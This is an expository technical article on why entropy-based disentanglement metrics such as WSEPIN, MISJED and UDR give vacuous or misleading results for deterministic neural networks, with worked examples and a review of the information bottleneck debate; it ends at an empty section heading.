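# Why mutual-information and conditional-entropy disentanglement metrics fail for deterministic neural networks

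## Entropy, disentanglement and deterministic networks

Disentanglement metrics score how cleanly a neural network separates properties of its input, such as an object's shape and position, into different parts of its internal representation. Several of these metrics come from work on variational autoencoders, whose encoders are random, and use the conditional entropy H(Z|X) and the mutual information I(X;Z), where X is the input and Z the representation. An ordinary network computes Z from X without randomness, so a metric that works on a variational autoencoder can return a value that was known before training. Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, called such measures "provably vacuous" for ordinary networks.

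Disentanglement has no single agreed definition, as Ness and colleagues point out, but it usually means that separate components of a representation stand for separate properties of the data, called factors of variation. For example, dSprites is a set of synthetic images that each show one simple shape. The images differ in five factors, which *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) lists as shape (square, ellipse or heart), scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. Suppose a network turns each image into a vector Z of five numbers, and call each number z_i a unit. The representation is disentangled if z_1 changes only when the shape moves horizontally, z_2 only when it moves vertically, and so on for the other factors. It is entangled if moving the shape horizontally changes all five numbers, even though the five numbers together may identify the image just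 as well.

Definitions of disentanglement vary in strictness. The survey *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025) gives a version due to Eastwood and Williams, in which each unit captures at most one factor, though two units may capture the same one. All the definitions mainly concern how information is spread over the units, rather than how much there is in total.

### Entropy and mutual information

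The entropy H of a discrete variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. For a variable Z that takes the value z with probability p(z),

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log2 p(z).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The shape factor in dSprites takes three equally likely values, so its entropy is log2 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Entropy is never negative, and it is zero when one outcome is certain.

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one variable when another is known. For example, a unit U might output 1 for a square and 0 for an ellipse or a heart, with all three shapes equally likely. An observer who sees a 1 knows the shape, so no uncertainty remains. An observer who sees a 0, which happens two thirds of the time, has 1 bit of uncertainty left, because the shape could be either an ellipse or a heart. The average is H(shape|U) = 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.667 bits.

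Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. Here, I(shape;U) = H(shape) − H(shape|U) = 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(U) − H(U|shape) = 0.918 − 0 = 0.918 bits, where H(U|shape) is zero because the shape determines U. Everything below uses this second form of calculation, in which the conditional entropy is zero because one variable is a function of the other.

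*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) emphasises that mutual information does not change under invertible transformations of either variable. Suppose a network stores horizontal position in z_1 and vertical position in z_2, and we replace the two units with their sum and their difference. The new pair still determines both positions, so I(X;Z) is unchanged, but the representation is no longer disentangled. The mutual information between the input and the whole representation therefore cannot measure disentanglement by itself, in any kind of model. A metric has to measure single units or compare several information terms.

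Variables with a probability density need a different quantity, differential entropy:

h(Z) = −∫ p(z) log2 p(z) dz.

For a variable spread evenly over an interval, the differential entropy h is the base-2 logarithm of the interval's width, which gives 3 bits for width 8, 0 bits for width 1 and −2 bits for width 1/4. So h can be negative, and it goes to minus infinity as the interval shrinks to a point. It also depends on units of measurement, since doubling every value of Z adds one bit without adding any information. This dependence cancels in the mutual information I(X;Z) = h(Z) − h(Z|X), because it subtracts one differential entropy from another, but only if both terms are finite.

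### Stochastic and deterministic encoders

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, learns to compress an input into a small vector and to rebuild the input from that vector. Its encoder is stochastic: for each input x it gives a whole distribution over representations, written q(z|x). Yang, Bi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information*, write the usual construction as

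z = μ(x) + σ(x) ⊙ ε,

where the network computes the vectors μ(x) and σ(x), ε is fresh Gaussian noise, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If a unit has μ = 0.40 and σ = 0.05 for some picture of a heart, encoding that picture twice might give 0.43 and then 0.37. The conditional entropy h(z|x) is then the entropy of the noise, about −2.3 bits for σ = 0.05. Training sets σ, so this number carries some information about what the model has learned.

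*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) defines a deterministic network as one whose output and internal representations are all deterministic functions of the input, so the same input always produces the same representation. Standard convolutional networks and transformers fit this definition once their weights are fixed. Random starting weights and a random order of training examples affect which function the network learns, but the trained network is still deterministic.

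Dropout makes a network's output random during training by switching units off at random, to keep the network from relying on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off when they put the network to use. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) gives this as the reason for treating a deep network's conditional entropy as zero in the typical case, since the function that counts is the one at test time.

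Leaving dropout on would not necessarily help either. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, proved that with continuous inputs and the usual activation functions, on-off dropout still leaves I(X;Z) infinite. Dropout leaves every unit on with positive probability, and Z is then the same infinitely precise function of X as before, so the average information is infinite. The exception is dropout that almost surely blocks the flow through the network, which makes the mutual information zero. Multiplying the units by continuous noise, such as Gaussian noise with mean 1, does make I(X;Z) finite under mild conditions on the inputs and the network, because it blurs the units' values.

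### What happens when Z = f(X)

Write the deterministic network as a function f, so that Z = f(X), and suppose that Z is discrete. For any particular input x, Z equals f(x) with probability 1, and the entropy of a certain outcome is zero. Averaging over inputs gives H(Z|X) = 0, and therefore

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) = H(Z).

The conditional entropy is zero whether the network is trained, untrained or badly broken. The mutual information can still vary, because H(Z) depends on how f groups the inputs. *GILBO* (2018), a paper on measuring information in generative models, gives a simple example. The sign function maps any real number between −1 and 1 to its sign, so the output has two equally likely values and the mutual information is 1 bit. A function that cut the same range into four equal parts would give 2 bits. Mutual information is a valid measure of how evenly the network's outputs are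 spread over their possible values, but this measurement is limited and does not involve the factors of variation.

Experiments usually involve a finite dataset, and the analyst treats X as a uniform draw from n stored examples, so H(X) = log2 n. Suppose also that f is injective on those examples, meaning that it never sends two of them to the same vector. Then Z has n different values, each with probability 1/n, and

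I(X;Z) = H(Z) = log2 n.

For 50,000 images, the mutual information is 15.6 bits. The weights do not appear in the formula, so the value stays the same after further training, or after replacing the weights with any others that map the images to different vectors. Injectivity on a finite dataset is also common. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy state that it holds for almost all weights when the activation function is strictly increasing. If two of the 50,000 images do map to the same vector, the mutual information falls by only 0.00004 bits.

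A small example shows how this affects a disentanglement score. Suppose a dataset has 1,024 images of the same heart, one for each combination of 32 horizontal positions a and 32 vertical positions b, both numbered from 0 to 31. A unit that outputs exactly a has 5 bits of mutual information with the image. If the unit also encodes a trace of vertical position and outputs a + 0.01b, all 1,024 outputs are different and the mutual information rises to 10 bits. A unit that mixes the two positions thoroughly, such as a + 1.414b, also has 1,024 different outputs, so it gets the same score as the almost clean unit. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy trace the degeneracy to the ability of deterministic networks to store information in arbitrarily fine variations of their activations.

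Adilova and colleagues note that mutual information with a label is always finite when the label is a discrete class. But for a whole layer that is injective on the stored examples, it equals the mutual information between the input and the label, which depends only on the dataset.

In the remaining case, X is continuous and Z has a density. Yang and colleagues derive the conditional entropy by dividing the range of Z into bins of width Δ. Given x, the value f(x) always falls into the same bin, so the entropy of the bin number is zero. For a single unit and narrow bins, a standard result is that this entropy is approximately h(Z|X = x) − log2 Δ. Setting this to zero gives h(Z|X = x) ≈ log2 Δ, which is about −10 bits for bins a thousandth wide and −20 bits for bins a millionth wide. As the bin width approaches zero, log2 Δ decreases without bound, so h(Z|X) is minus infinity. If h(Z) is finite,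 the mutual information h(Z) − h(Z|X) is plus infinity.

Papers often write H for both discrete and differential entropy, so the same expression H(Z|X) can be zero in one paper and minus infinity in another. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019) give both values in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*. Their image inputs were discrete, so they could use discrete entropy, for which the value of zero is harmless, but they warned that continuous inputs require added noise or discretisation.

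### The definition that covers every case

Subtracting minus infinity leaves a technical gap in the derivation. The textbook formula for the mutual information of continuous variables integrates over their joint density, but no joint density exists when Z = f(X). For example, with one input number and one unit, every possible pair (x, z) lies on the graph of f, and a density over the plane cannot put all its probability on a curve with zero area.

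Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, therefore go back to the general definition:

I(X;Z) = sup over P, Q of I([X]_P ; [Z]_Q).

Here P and Q partition the ranges of X and Z into finitely many cells, and [X]_P is the cell that contains X. Each term on the right is an ordinary discrete mutual information. The supremum is the smallest number that none of these terms exceeds, or infinity if they grow without limit.

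To prove that a deterministic network has infinite mutual information, they divide the range of Z into n cells of probability 1/n each, which is possible because Z has a density and no single value has positive probability. The cells for X are the sets of inputs that f maps into each cell of Z. Each cell of X then corresponds to exactly one cell of Z, so the discretised mutual information is log2 n, which is 3 bits for 8 cells and about 20 bits for a million. Since n can be arbitrarily large, the supremum is infinite. The argument also holds if f is well behaved only on a region of the input space with probability δ between 0 and 1, because the bound still grows in proportion to δ log2 n.

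The same definition gives the earlier finite values. With the sign function, Z takes only two values, so a partition can distinguish at most two cases and the supremum is 1 bit. With n stored examples and an injective f, the supremum is log2 n bits.

The argument with n cells also shows that the mutual information can be infinite even when a deterministic network is not invertible, although *GILBO* states that invertibility is required. An example is the absolute value of a number x drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. This function merges every x with −x, so it is not invertible, but its output has a density, so the argument still applies. Losing the sign removes only one bit, which leaves the mutual information infinite. For it to be finite, the network must merge inputs much more heavily, so that Z takes only discrete values.

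Computers do not hold real numbers, so no information value in an actual network is infinite. *GILBO* puts the information that a floating-point number keeps about the underlying real number at 26 bits per dimension, and *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* likewise treats a finite set of inputs as the realistic case. But finite precision only moves the network into the case of stored examples, where the value is constant instead of infinite. Ten units at 26 bits each can hold 260 bits, and telling 50,000 images apart takes only 15.6, so finite precision alone is unlikely to make the network merge them. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) also states that the values are infinite for continuous inputs under common conditions, and constant or otherwise uninformative for finite ones.

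### Noise that shrinks to nothing

A single Gaussian unit shows how a stochastic encoder turns into a deterministic one. Let X be standard normal, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Z = X + noise, where the noise is Gaussian, independent of X, and has standard deviation s. A Gaussian variable with variance v has differential entropy 0.5 log2(2πe v). The variance of Z is 1 + s². For someone who knows X, the only uncertainty left in Z is the noise, with variance s², so h(Z|X) is simply the entropy of the noise, a step that Nash and colleagues use for noisy network activations in general. Subtracting gives

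I(X;Z) = 0.5 log2(2πe(1 + s²)) − 0.5 log2(2πe s²) = 0.5 log2(1 + 1/s²).

| Noise s | h(Z), bits | h(Z\|X), bits | I(X;Z), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.547 | 2.047 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 2.054 | −1.275 | 3.329 |
| 0.01 | 2.047 | −4.597 | 6.644 |
| 0.001 | 2.047 | −7.919 | 9.966 |

Below s = 0.1 the distribution of Z hardly changes, and h(Z) settles at 2.047 bits. The conditional entropy keeps dropping, by 3.32 bits for every tenfold reduction in noise. The mutual information rises by the same amount each time, so it grows without bound as s goes to 0.

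The value is finite for any positive s, and not only in the toy case. Adilova and colleagues point out that adding Gaussian noise to f(X) gives a finite mutual information whenever f(X) has finite variance, by a classical result on the capacity of noisy channels. On similar grounds, Yang and colleagues suggest studying deterministic representations by adding continuous noise and letting it shrink. But in a deterministic network the analyst has to choose s, and the result in the table is 3.3 bits or 10 bits depending on that choice. In a VAE, the noise is part of the model, and training determines its size.

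Comparing two networks at the same s is safer than relying on absolute values, because both share the same arbitrary choice, but the result still depends on the scale of their activations. Replacing X by 2X in the example raises the mutual information at s = 0.1 from 3.33 to 4.32 bits, and the gap approaches exactly 1 bit as s shrinks. In a real network, the next layer could halve its weights on X to cancel the doubling and leave every output unchanged, but the comparison would still favour the rescaled unit by about 1 bit.

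Cvitkovic and Koliander proposed replacing the quantity with conserved differential information, which is the differential entropy of f(X) minus the average logarithm of how much f stretches space around each input. It needs no added noise and is unaffected by rescaling, because doubling the output adds one bit to each term and the two cancel. For an invertible f, however, it equals h(X), the differential entropy of the input, so it is again the same for every invertible network.

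## Metrics built on the random encoder of a variational autoencoder

Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, proposed several disentanglement scores that use the whole distribution q(z|x) of a random encoder. Two of them, WSEPIN and MISJED, need no labels for the factors of variation, so they also work on photographs and other data whose factors nobody has listed. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, limited their review to metrics that need labels because very few label-free metrics exist.

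### Informativeness and separability

Do and Tran define the informativeness of a unit as its mutual information with the input:

I(X;z_i) = H(z_i) − H(z_i|X).

In a VAE, this makes a unit informative when the encoder's noise is small compared with the unit's overall spread. Do and Tran treat H(z_i) as roughly fixed, so they take a small H(z_i|X) as the sign of an informative unit. "Noisy" units, for which the encoder gives the same standard normal distribution for every input, have zero informativeness.

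Two units are separable if they share no information about the input. A stricter condition, full separability, requires z_i to be independent of all the other units together, which we can call z_rest. Pure noise meets both conditions, so separability is only useful in combination with informativeness. Do and Tran combine them in one quantity:

I(X;z_i|z_rest) = I(X;Z) − I(X;z_rest).

This is the information about the input that the representation would lose without z_i. Suppose the input is two independent standard normal variables, a and b, and the encoder adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each of two units. If one unit stores a and the other stores b, removing either loses 3.33 bits, which is all the information that unit had. If both units store a, each still has an informativeness of 3.33 bits, but removing one loses only 0.50 bits. Some information is still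 lost because two noisy copies of a give a better estimate than one.

### WSEPIN and MISJED

WSEPIN is a weighted average of this quantity over all units, and the weights are the units' shares of informativeness:

WSEPIN = Σ ρ_i I(X;z_i|z_rest), where ρ_i = I(X;z_i) / Σ_j I(X;z_j).

Do and Tran designed WSEPIN to give high scores to models whose units each hold a lot of information that no other unit has. Its weights keep noisy units from lowering the score. Suppose one model has 10 units and another has 20, and each has five disentangled units, with the rest noise. A plain average would give the second model half the score of the first, although the two are equally good. Noisy units have a weight of zero, so WSEPIN gives both models the same score. A related metric, SEPIN@k, solves the same problem by averaging over only the k best units.

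In the Gaussian example, WSEPIN is 3.33 bits for the units that store a and b, and 0.50 bits for the two copies of a. But it is also 3.33 bits if the units store (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, because these are also independent and standard normal. So even in a VAE, units can have a high WSEPIN without matching the factors.

MISJED compares two units at a time, and a low score is good. Write z̄_i for the mean of a unit's distribution for a given input, which is its value before the encoder adds noise. Then

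MISJED(z_i, z_j) = H(z_i) + H(z_j) − H(z̄_i, z̄_j)
= I(z_i;z_j) + [H(z_i, z_j) − H(z̄_i, z̄_j)].

The first term in the second line penalises dependence between the units, and the bracket penalises noise. Do and Tran added the bracket because two units of pure noise are independent, so I(z_i;z_j) alone would give them a perfect score. A unit of pure noise has the same mean for every input, so the entropy of the means is low and MISJED is high.

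### Results on FactorVAE and β-VAE models

Do and Tran tested their metrics on two variants of the VAE. A β-VAE multiplies the training penalty that pulls q(z|x) towards a standard normal distribution by a number β, which makes the units discard more information. FactorVAE adds a separate penalty for dependence between units. The β-VAEs with β = 10 had the highest WSEPIN, but much of the information in their units did not correspond to the true factors. The FactorVAE units held less information but usually reflected the factors more accurately. Do and Tran concluded that a proper evaluation should use factor labels. The rotated units in the Gaussian example show how WSEPIN can fail to reflect whether units match the true factors.

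WSEPIN was also hard to estimate. When Do and Tran increased the number of units in a β-VAE from 10 to 15 or 20, some estimates of I(X;z_i|z_rest) were negative, although the true value cannot be. The calculation subtracts one large estimate from another, so small errors in either can exceed the difference. The encoder noise in these experiments at least kept both terms finite.

### The same formulas without noise

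Now suppose that the encoder is deterministic and that we calculate the scores exactly on n stored examples. H(z_i|X) is zero for every unit. By Do and Tran's reading, in which a small H(z_i|X) marks a good unit, every unit of every deterministic network gets the top mark, even if the weights are random. If each unit also gives a different value to every example, H(z_i) is log2 n for all of them. With L units, the WSEPIN weights are then

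ρ_i = log2 n / (L log2 n) = 1/L,

and removing a unit from a network with at least two loses nothing:

I(X;z_i|z_rest) = log2 n − log2 n = 0.

WSEPIN is therefore zero, its worst possible value, whatever the network has learned.

In a deterministic network, the mean and the sample coincide (z̄_i = z_i), so the bracket in MISJED vanishes. Only I(z_i;z_j) remains, which Do and Tran had rejected. They considered it an advantage that their metrics use the full distribution q(z|x), while most others use only its mean. A deterministic network removes this advantage because all of the probability in q(z|x) is at the mean.

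The scores change abruptly on the 1,024 heart images, where a is the heart's horizontal position and b is its vertical position. All values below are exact and in bits.

| What the two units output | Informativeness of each | WSEPIN | MISJED |
|---|---|---|---|
| a; b | 5; 5 | 5 | 0 |
| a + 0.01b; b + 0.01a | 10; 10 | 0 | 10 |
| a + 1.414b; b + 1.414a | 10; 10 | 0 | 10 |
| a; constant | 5; 0 | 5 | 0 |

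The perfectly clean network in the first row scores well, so the metrics do not give every deterministic network the same scores. But a 1% trace of the other position takes both scores from their best values to their worst, and thorough mixing cannot make them worse. A trained network is very unlikely to have perfectly clean units, so it will almost always get the worst scores, like the networks in the second and third rows.

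In the last row, the second unit is constant and the network has lost the vertical position, yet it gets the same WSEPIN and MISJED as the perfect network. A constant unit is the deterministic counterpart of a noisy one, since neither carries information about the input. Do and Tran designed MISJED to penalise such uninformative units, but without noise it gives them a perfect score.

WSEPIN falls to zero even more easily in a large layer. It is zero whenever the remaining units together still distinguish all the examples, whichever unit is removed, even if no single unit distinguishes them alone. In a layer with hundreds of units, one unit is rarely indispensable. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (2021) points out that I(X;z_i|z_rest) is an upper bound on the information found only in z_i. A value of zero therefore correctly indicates that no unit contains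 unique information about which image the network received, but it doesn't show whether a unit responds to one factor or to several.

### Continuous inputs

With continuous inputs, I(X;Z) and I(X;z_rest) are usually both infinite. The difference in WSEPIN is then infinity minus infinity, and the weights are infinity divided by infinity. We can avoid the subtraction by defining I(X;z_i|z_rest) directly as the information about X that z_i adds beyond the other units. If the two positions are continuous and the units store a and b, each unit adds infinite information. But if a third unit stores a + b, each unit adds zero information, because any two units determine the third.

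Infinite values are common but not universal. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* cites Amjad and Geiger's proof that they occur when inputs have a continuous component and activation functions are smooth with a strictly positive slope, such as tanh. The ReLU function does not meet this condition because it replaces negative values with zero. The paper gives examples of ReLU networks that map two groups of inputs to two single points, so the whole representation has at most 1 bit of entropy, and notes that trained classifiers often behave similarly. WSEPIN is then finite, but it is still zero if at least two units differ between the two points, because each of those units alone identifies the group.

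MISJED does better in the continuous case. If two units have a joint density, I(z_i;z_j) is usually finite and measures how strongly they depend on each other. Its value can differ between networks, so it reflects what a network has learned. MISJED is still a poor measure of disentanglement, because the rotated units (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are independent and would get a perfect score of zero.

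Adding a little noise, as Yang and colleagues suggest, would restore some of WSEPIN's ability to rank networks, because separate units score higher than duplicated units at any noise level. But reducing the noise in the Gaussian example from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the score for the separate units and leaves the duplicates at about 0.50 bits, so the gap depends mostly on the noise level the analyst chooses.

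### What the binned estimator returns

Do and Tran estimated the informativeness of a single unit by dividing the range from −4 to 4 into bins, usually 100, and calculating how much of q(z_i|x) falls into each. For a deterministic unit, the binned H(z_i|X) is zero, so the estimate equals the entropy of the binned unit, which measures how widely its values spread over the range.

For a unit with a standard normal distribution, bins of width 0.08 give 5.69 bits. Shrinking the unit's standard deviation to 0.5 lowers the estimate to 4.69 bits, and shrinking it to 0.1 lowers the estimate to 2.41 bits. As with added noise, such differences may reflect only the scale of the unit. The estimate can also be higher for a mixed unit than for a clean one. In the heart images, bins of width 1 give exactly 5 bits for both a and a + 0.01b, so binning solves the problem of tiny traces. But they give about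 6 bits for a + 1.414b, because its values cover a wider range. The range of the bins is also hard to choose. Do and Tran chose −4 to 4 because most values in their models fell within it, but an ordinary classifier has no training penalty that keeps its activations there.

Do and Tran's experiments included an adversarial autoencoder (AAE), which they treated as deterministic. An AAE learns to rebuild its inputs while a second network pushes the overall distribution of its representations towards a standard normal distribution. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, all the AAE's units had about equally high informativeness. Do and Tran correctly explained that H(z_i|X) was zero and H(z_i) was the entropy of a standard normal variable. The estimate therefore followed from the distribution that training had imposed on the units, and it would have been the same for any other units with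 that distribution.

High informativeness did not mean high disentanglement. On dSprites, a label-based score that compares the best unit for a factor with the second best was 0.079 for the AAE on the scale factor, against 0.714 for FactorVAE. The informativeness scores did show a real difference between the AAE's ten units on dSprites, as five scored high and the other five scored close to zero. Since the encoder was deterministic, the values of each low-scoring unit must have fallen almost entirely within one bin. This is useful, but the variance of each unit would show it just as well.

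The MISJED scores on CelebA show the loss of the noise term. Do and Tran ranked each model's units by informativeness and compared pairs from the top and bottom of the ranking. The scores are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Model | Two most informative units | Most and least informative | Two of the least informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.008 | 2.476 | 4.858 |
| β-VAE | 0.113 | 3.413 | 6.661 |
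| AAE | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.021 |

MISJED clearly distinguishes informative units from noisy ones for the two VAEs, but it is practically constant for the AAE. Do and Tran took the AAE's score of 0.022, compared with 0.008 for FactorVAE, as a sign that its units were less independent. This interpretation seems doubtful to me because the scores are so small. Do and Tran used 50 bins per unit and a tenth of the data, and binned estimates from a limited sample tend to be slightly positive even for independent variables.

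Pairwise scores also miss redundancy among larger groups of units. The 162,770 training images have at most 17.3 bits of entropy, while 65 independent units with 5.69 bits each would have 370 bits in total. On these images the AAE's 65 units must therefore be highly redundant as a group, even though every pair in the table looks almost independent.

Binning cannot fix WSEPIN in the same way. Do and Tran bin only single units and estimate the entropy of larger groups by sampling. The sampling formula requires the density q(z|x), which a deterministic encoder does not have.

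### SEPIN on ordinary image encoders

Later papers have applied these metrics to encoders with and without noise. *TC-VAE* (2023) applied WSEPIN to VAE-type models, which it was designed for. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) applied SEPIN@k to ordinary image encoders. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two altered versions of one image and different vectors to different images. The paper's new method also forces every feature to be zero or positive.

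The paper estimated the information terms with InfoNCE, a lower bound on mutual information that depends on how well a scoring function picks out matching pairs among mismatched ones. Over the 100 best features, SEPIN was 0.0069 for the standard method and 0.0387 for the non-negative one. Over all features, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.0047 and 0.0048.

If we can still tell all the images apart by their remaining features, the exact value is zero for both methods, and the gap comes from the estimator. The non-negative features may be an exception because they are sparse. An image that activates only one feature becomes a row of zeros when we remove that feature, and we can no longer distinguish it from other images that activate only that feature. Some of the gap may therefore be real, but we cannot tell how much from the published scores.

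*Beyond Spectral Decomposition* (2024) used the same metric and the same kind of estimate. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) instead measured whether each feature responds to a single class of images and how its activity spreads over the classes. These scores require labels but do not depend on noise in the encoder.

### A score based on agreement between training runs

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) introduced another label-free score, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), for choosing between trained VAEs. It relies on the assumption that disentangled models trained from different random starting weights will learn the same units, apart from their order and sign, while entangled models will each mix the factors differently.

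UDR contains no mutual information. For two models, Duan and colleagues record the mean of each unit's distribution for every input, and then measure the similarity R between each unit of one model and each unit of the other. They use either a rank correlation or the weights of a sparse linear regression. For each unit they take its largest similarity r and calculate

r² / (sum of its similarities to all units in the other model).

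A unit with one match of 0.9 and no other similarities scores 0.9, while a unit with two matches of 0.5 scores 0.25. The UDR for the pair is the average score of the informative units in both models, and a model's final score is the median over its pairs.

The encoder's noise affects only which units count as informative. VAE training often switches units off by reducing them to standard normal noise, and Duan and colleagues found an average of 2.95 such units out of 10 in all but one of their six model classes. They exclude these units by counting a unit as informative only if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q(z_i|x) and the standard normal distribution is greater than 0.01. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

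For a Gaussian encoder with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence in nats is

0.5 (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

With μ = 0, the KL divergence from the standard normal prior is 1.81 at σ = 0.1, 4.11 at σ = 0.01 and 6.41 at σ = 0.001, and it goes to infinity as σ goes to zero. Any σ below about 0.90 puts it above the threshold, whatever the value of μ. A deterministic network has σ = 0, so every unit counts as informative, including one that always outputs zero.

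The rest of the score still works, because a deterministic unit has a value to compare even without noise. Suppose two networks each have 10 units, seven that match perfectly and three that are nearly constant and have no consistent match. With a working filter, UDR would be 14/14 = 1. Without one, the unmatched units add almost nothing to the sum but still count in the average, so UDR falls to about 14/20 = 0.7. Exactly constant units are also a problem, because their correlation with anything is undefined. A threshold on each unit's variance over the dataset would solve both problems. Duan and colleagues use one in their implementation of another metric, discarding units with a variance below 0.05.

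Agreement between training runs may not indicate disentanglement outside VAEs. Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 VAE models, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four label-based metrics, which correlated at 0.67 with one another. But they justify UDR with a theory of how VAEs in particular learn, and they warn that the assumption may not hold for other models. In an ordinary classifier, for example, the labels determine which output unit stands for which class, so separately trained classifiers would agree closely on their output units even if no unit represented a single factor such as position or colour.

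*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) used a version of UDR that takes the median correlation score between pairs of runs. This version omits the divergence term, which breaks when the encoder has no noise. Scores of this type have other weaknesses. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) used artificial encoders to examine metrics that test whether a model has recovered the true factors, and concluded that all existing ones can be misleading. Its analysis excludes stochastic encoders, so these failures occur even without encoder noise.

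## A small tanh classifier whose mutual information cannot change

Researchers first worked out this failure for trained networks during a dispute about how networks learn. The dispute began with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, which tracked I(X;Z) in each layer of a small classifier during training to test the information bottleneck theory. The theory holds that a good representation keeps the information in the input that helps predict the label Y and discards the rest. If training produces such representations, I(X;Z) should fall while I(Y;Z) stays high.

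The inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits, all equally likely, and the network sorted them into two classes. Its layers had widths 12-10-7-5-4-3-2 and used the tanh activation function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins, recorded which bin each unit's value fell into, and calculated both information terms from the binned values. They repeated this for 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples, and plotted I(X;Z) against I(Y;Z) for every layer in a graph called the information plane.

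For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. I(X;Z) then fell slowly for thousands of epochs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression. They attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each weight update from a random sample of the training data, and they believed compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

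### The fall disappears with ReLU

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the fall with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU and divided the full range of activations over training into 100 equal bins. The information about the input rose in every ReLU layer and never fell. Using a different estimator, they found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

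The other two claims did not hold up well either. Tanh networks compressed about as much when every weight update used the full training set, so compression did not require randomness in training. A tanh network trained on only 30% of the data compressed and still overfitted, while a network with linear activations generalised well without compressing.

Saxe and colleagues explained the role of tanh using a model with one unit. The input X is a standard normal variable, the unit outputs tanh(wX) for some weight w, and the estimated mutual information is the entropy of the bin that the output falls into. The table gives this estimate for four weights, with 30 bins between −1 and 1 for tanh and bins of the same width for ReLU.

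| Weight w | Tanh unit, bits | ReLU unit, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.64 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 4.88 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 5.11 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 6.80 |

With a weight of 0.1, the tanh unit's values stay close to zero and occupy only a few bins. With a weight of 1, they spread over the whole range. With a weight of 10 or more, most inputs produce values near −1 or 1, so most values fall into the two outermost bins and the entropy approaches 1 bit. Networks usually start training with small weights that grow, so a tanh unit's estimate rises and then falls. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so its positive values keep spreading into new bins as the weight grows. The true mutual information between X and the unbinned output is infinite in every row for both units.

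The original authors disputed the critique on OpenReview, claiming that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", according to *Information Bottleneck* (2021). But a more accurate estimator would not have shown compression in the tanh network, because the true mutual information does not change during training.

### The theorem for continuous inputs

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;Z) is infinite in a broad class of deterministic networks. The theorem has a condition on the inputs and a condition on the activation function:

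- At least part of the input's distribution must have a density, and this density must be continuous on a closed and bounded region.
- The activation function must either be smooth with a slope that is always positive, or be bi-Lipschitz, which means that it changes the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor in either direction. Tanh and the sigmoid function meet the first requirement. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero, meets the second.

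Under these conditions, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The exceptions, such as all-zero weights, together have probability zero when the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution.

The proof uses the rate at which entropy grows as bins shrink. If we divide an N-dimensional space into cubes and then halve their width, each cube splits into 2^N smaller ones, so the entropy of a variable with a density in that space grows by about N bits. This growth rate is the variable's dimension, and it can be defined even for variables without a density. Amjad and Geiger mostly use a version called the correlation dimension, which replaces the entropy with −log2 Σ p², because known theorems describe how it behaves under linear maps.

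They then follow the dimension through the network, starting from N at the input. For almost every weight matrix, multiplication reduces the dimension only if the next layer has fewer units than the current dimension. Adding a bias shifts every point by the same amount, and the activation function stretches or shrinks distances by a limited factor, so neither changes the dimension. Each layer's dimension therefore equals the width of the narrowest layer up to that point, including the input, and is at least 1.

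The ordinary entropy of the binned layer grows at least as fast as the version with squares. But given X, the layer's bin has zero entropy at any bin width, so the binned mutual information grows without limit as the bins shrink. If the small tanh classifier had continuous inputs, its four-unit layer would have dimension 4, and each halving of the bin width would eventually add about 4 bits.

This result is more general than the argument by Cvitkovic and Koliander, which requires Z to have a density. The output of a 10-unit layer fed by a 7-unit layer has no density, because its values lie on a seven-dimensional surface in a ten-dimensional space, but Amjad and Geiger's theorem still applies to it.

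### Twelve bits at every layer and epoch

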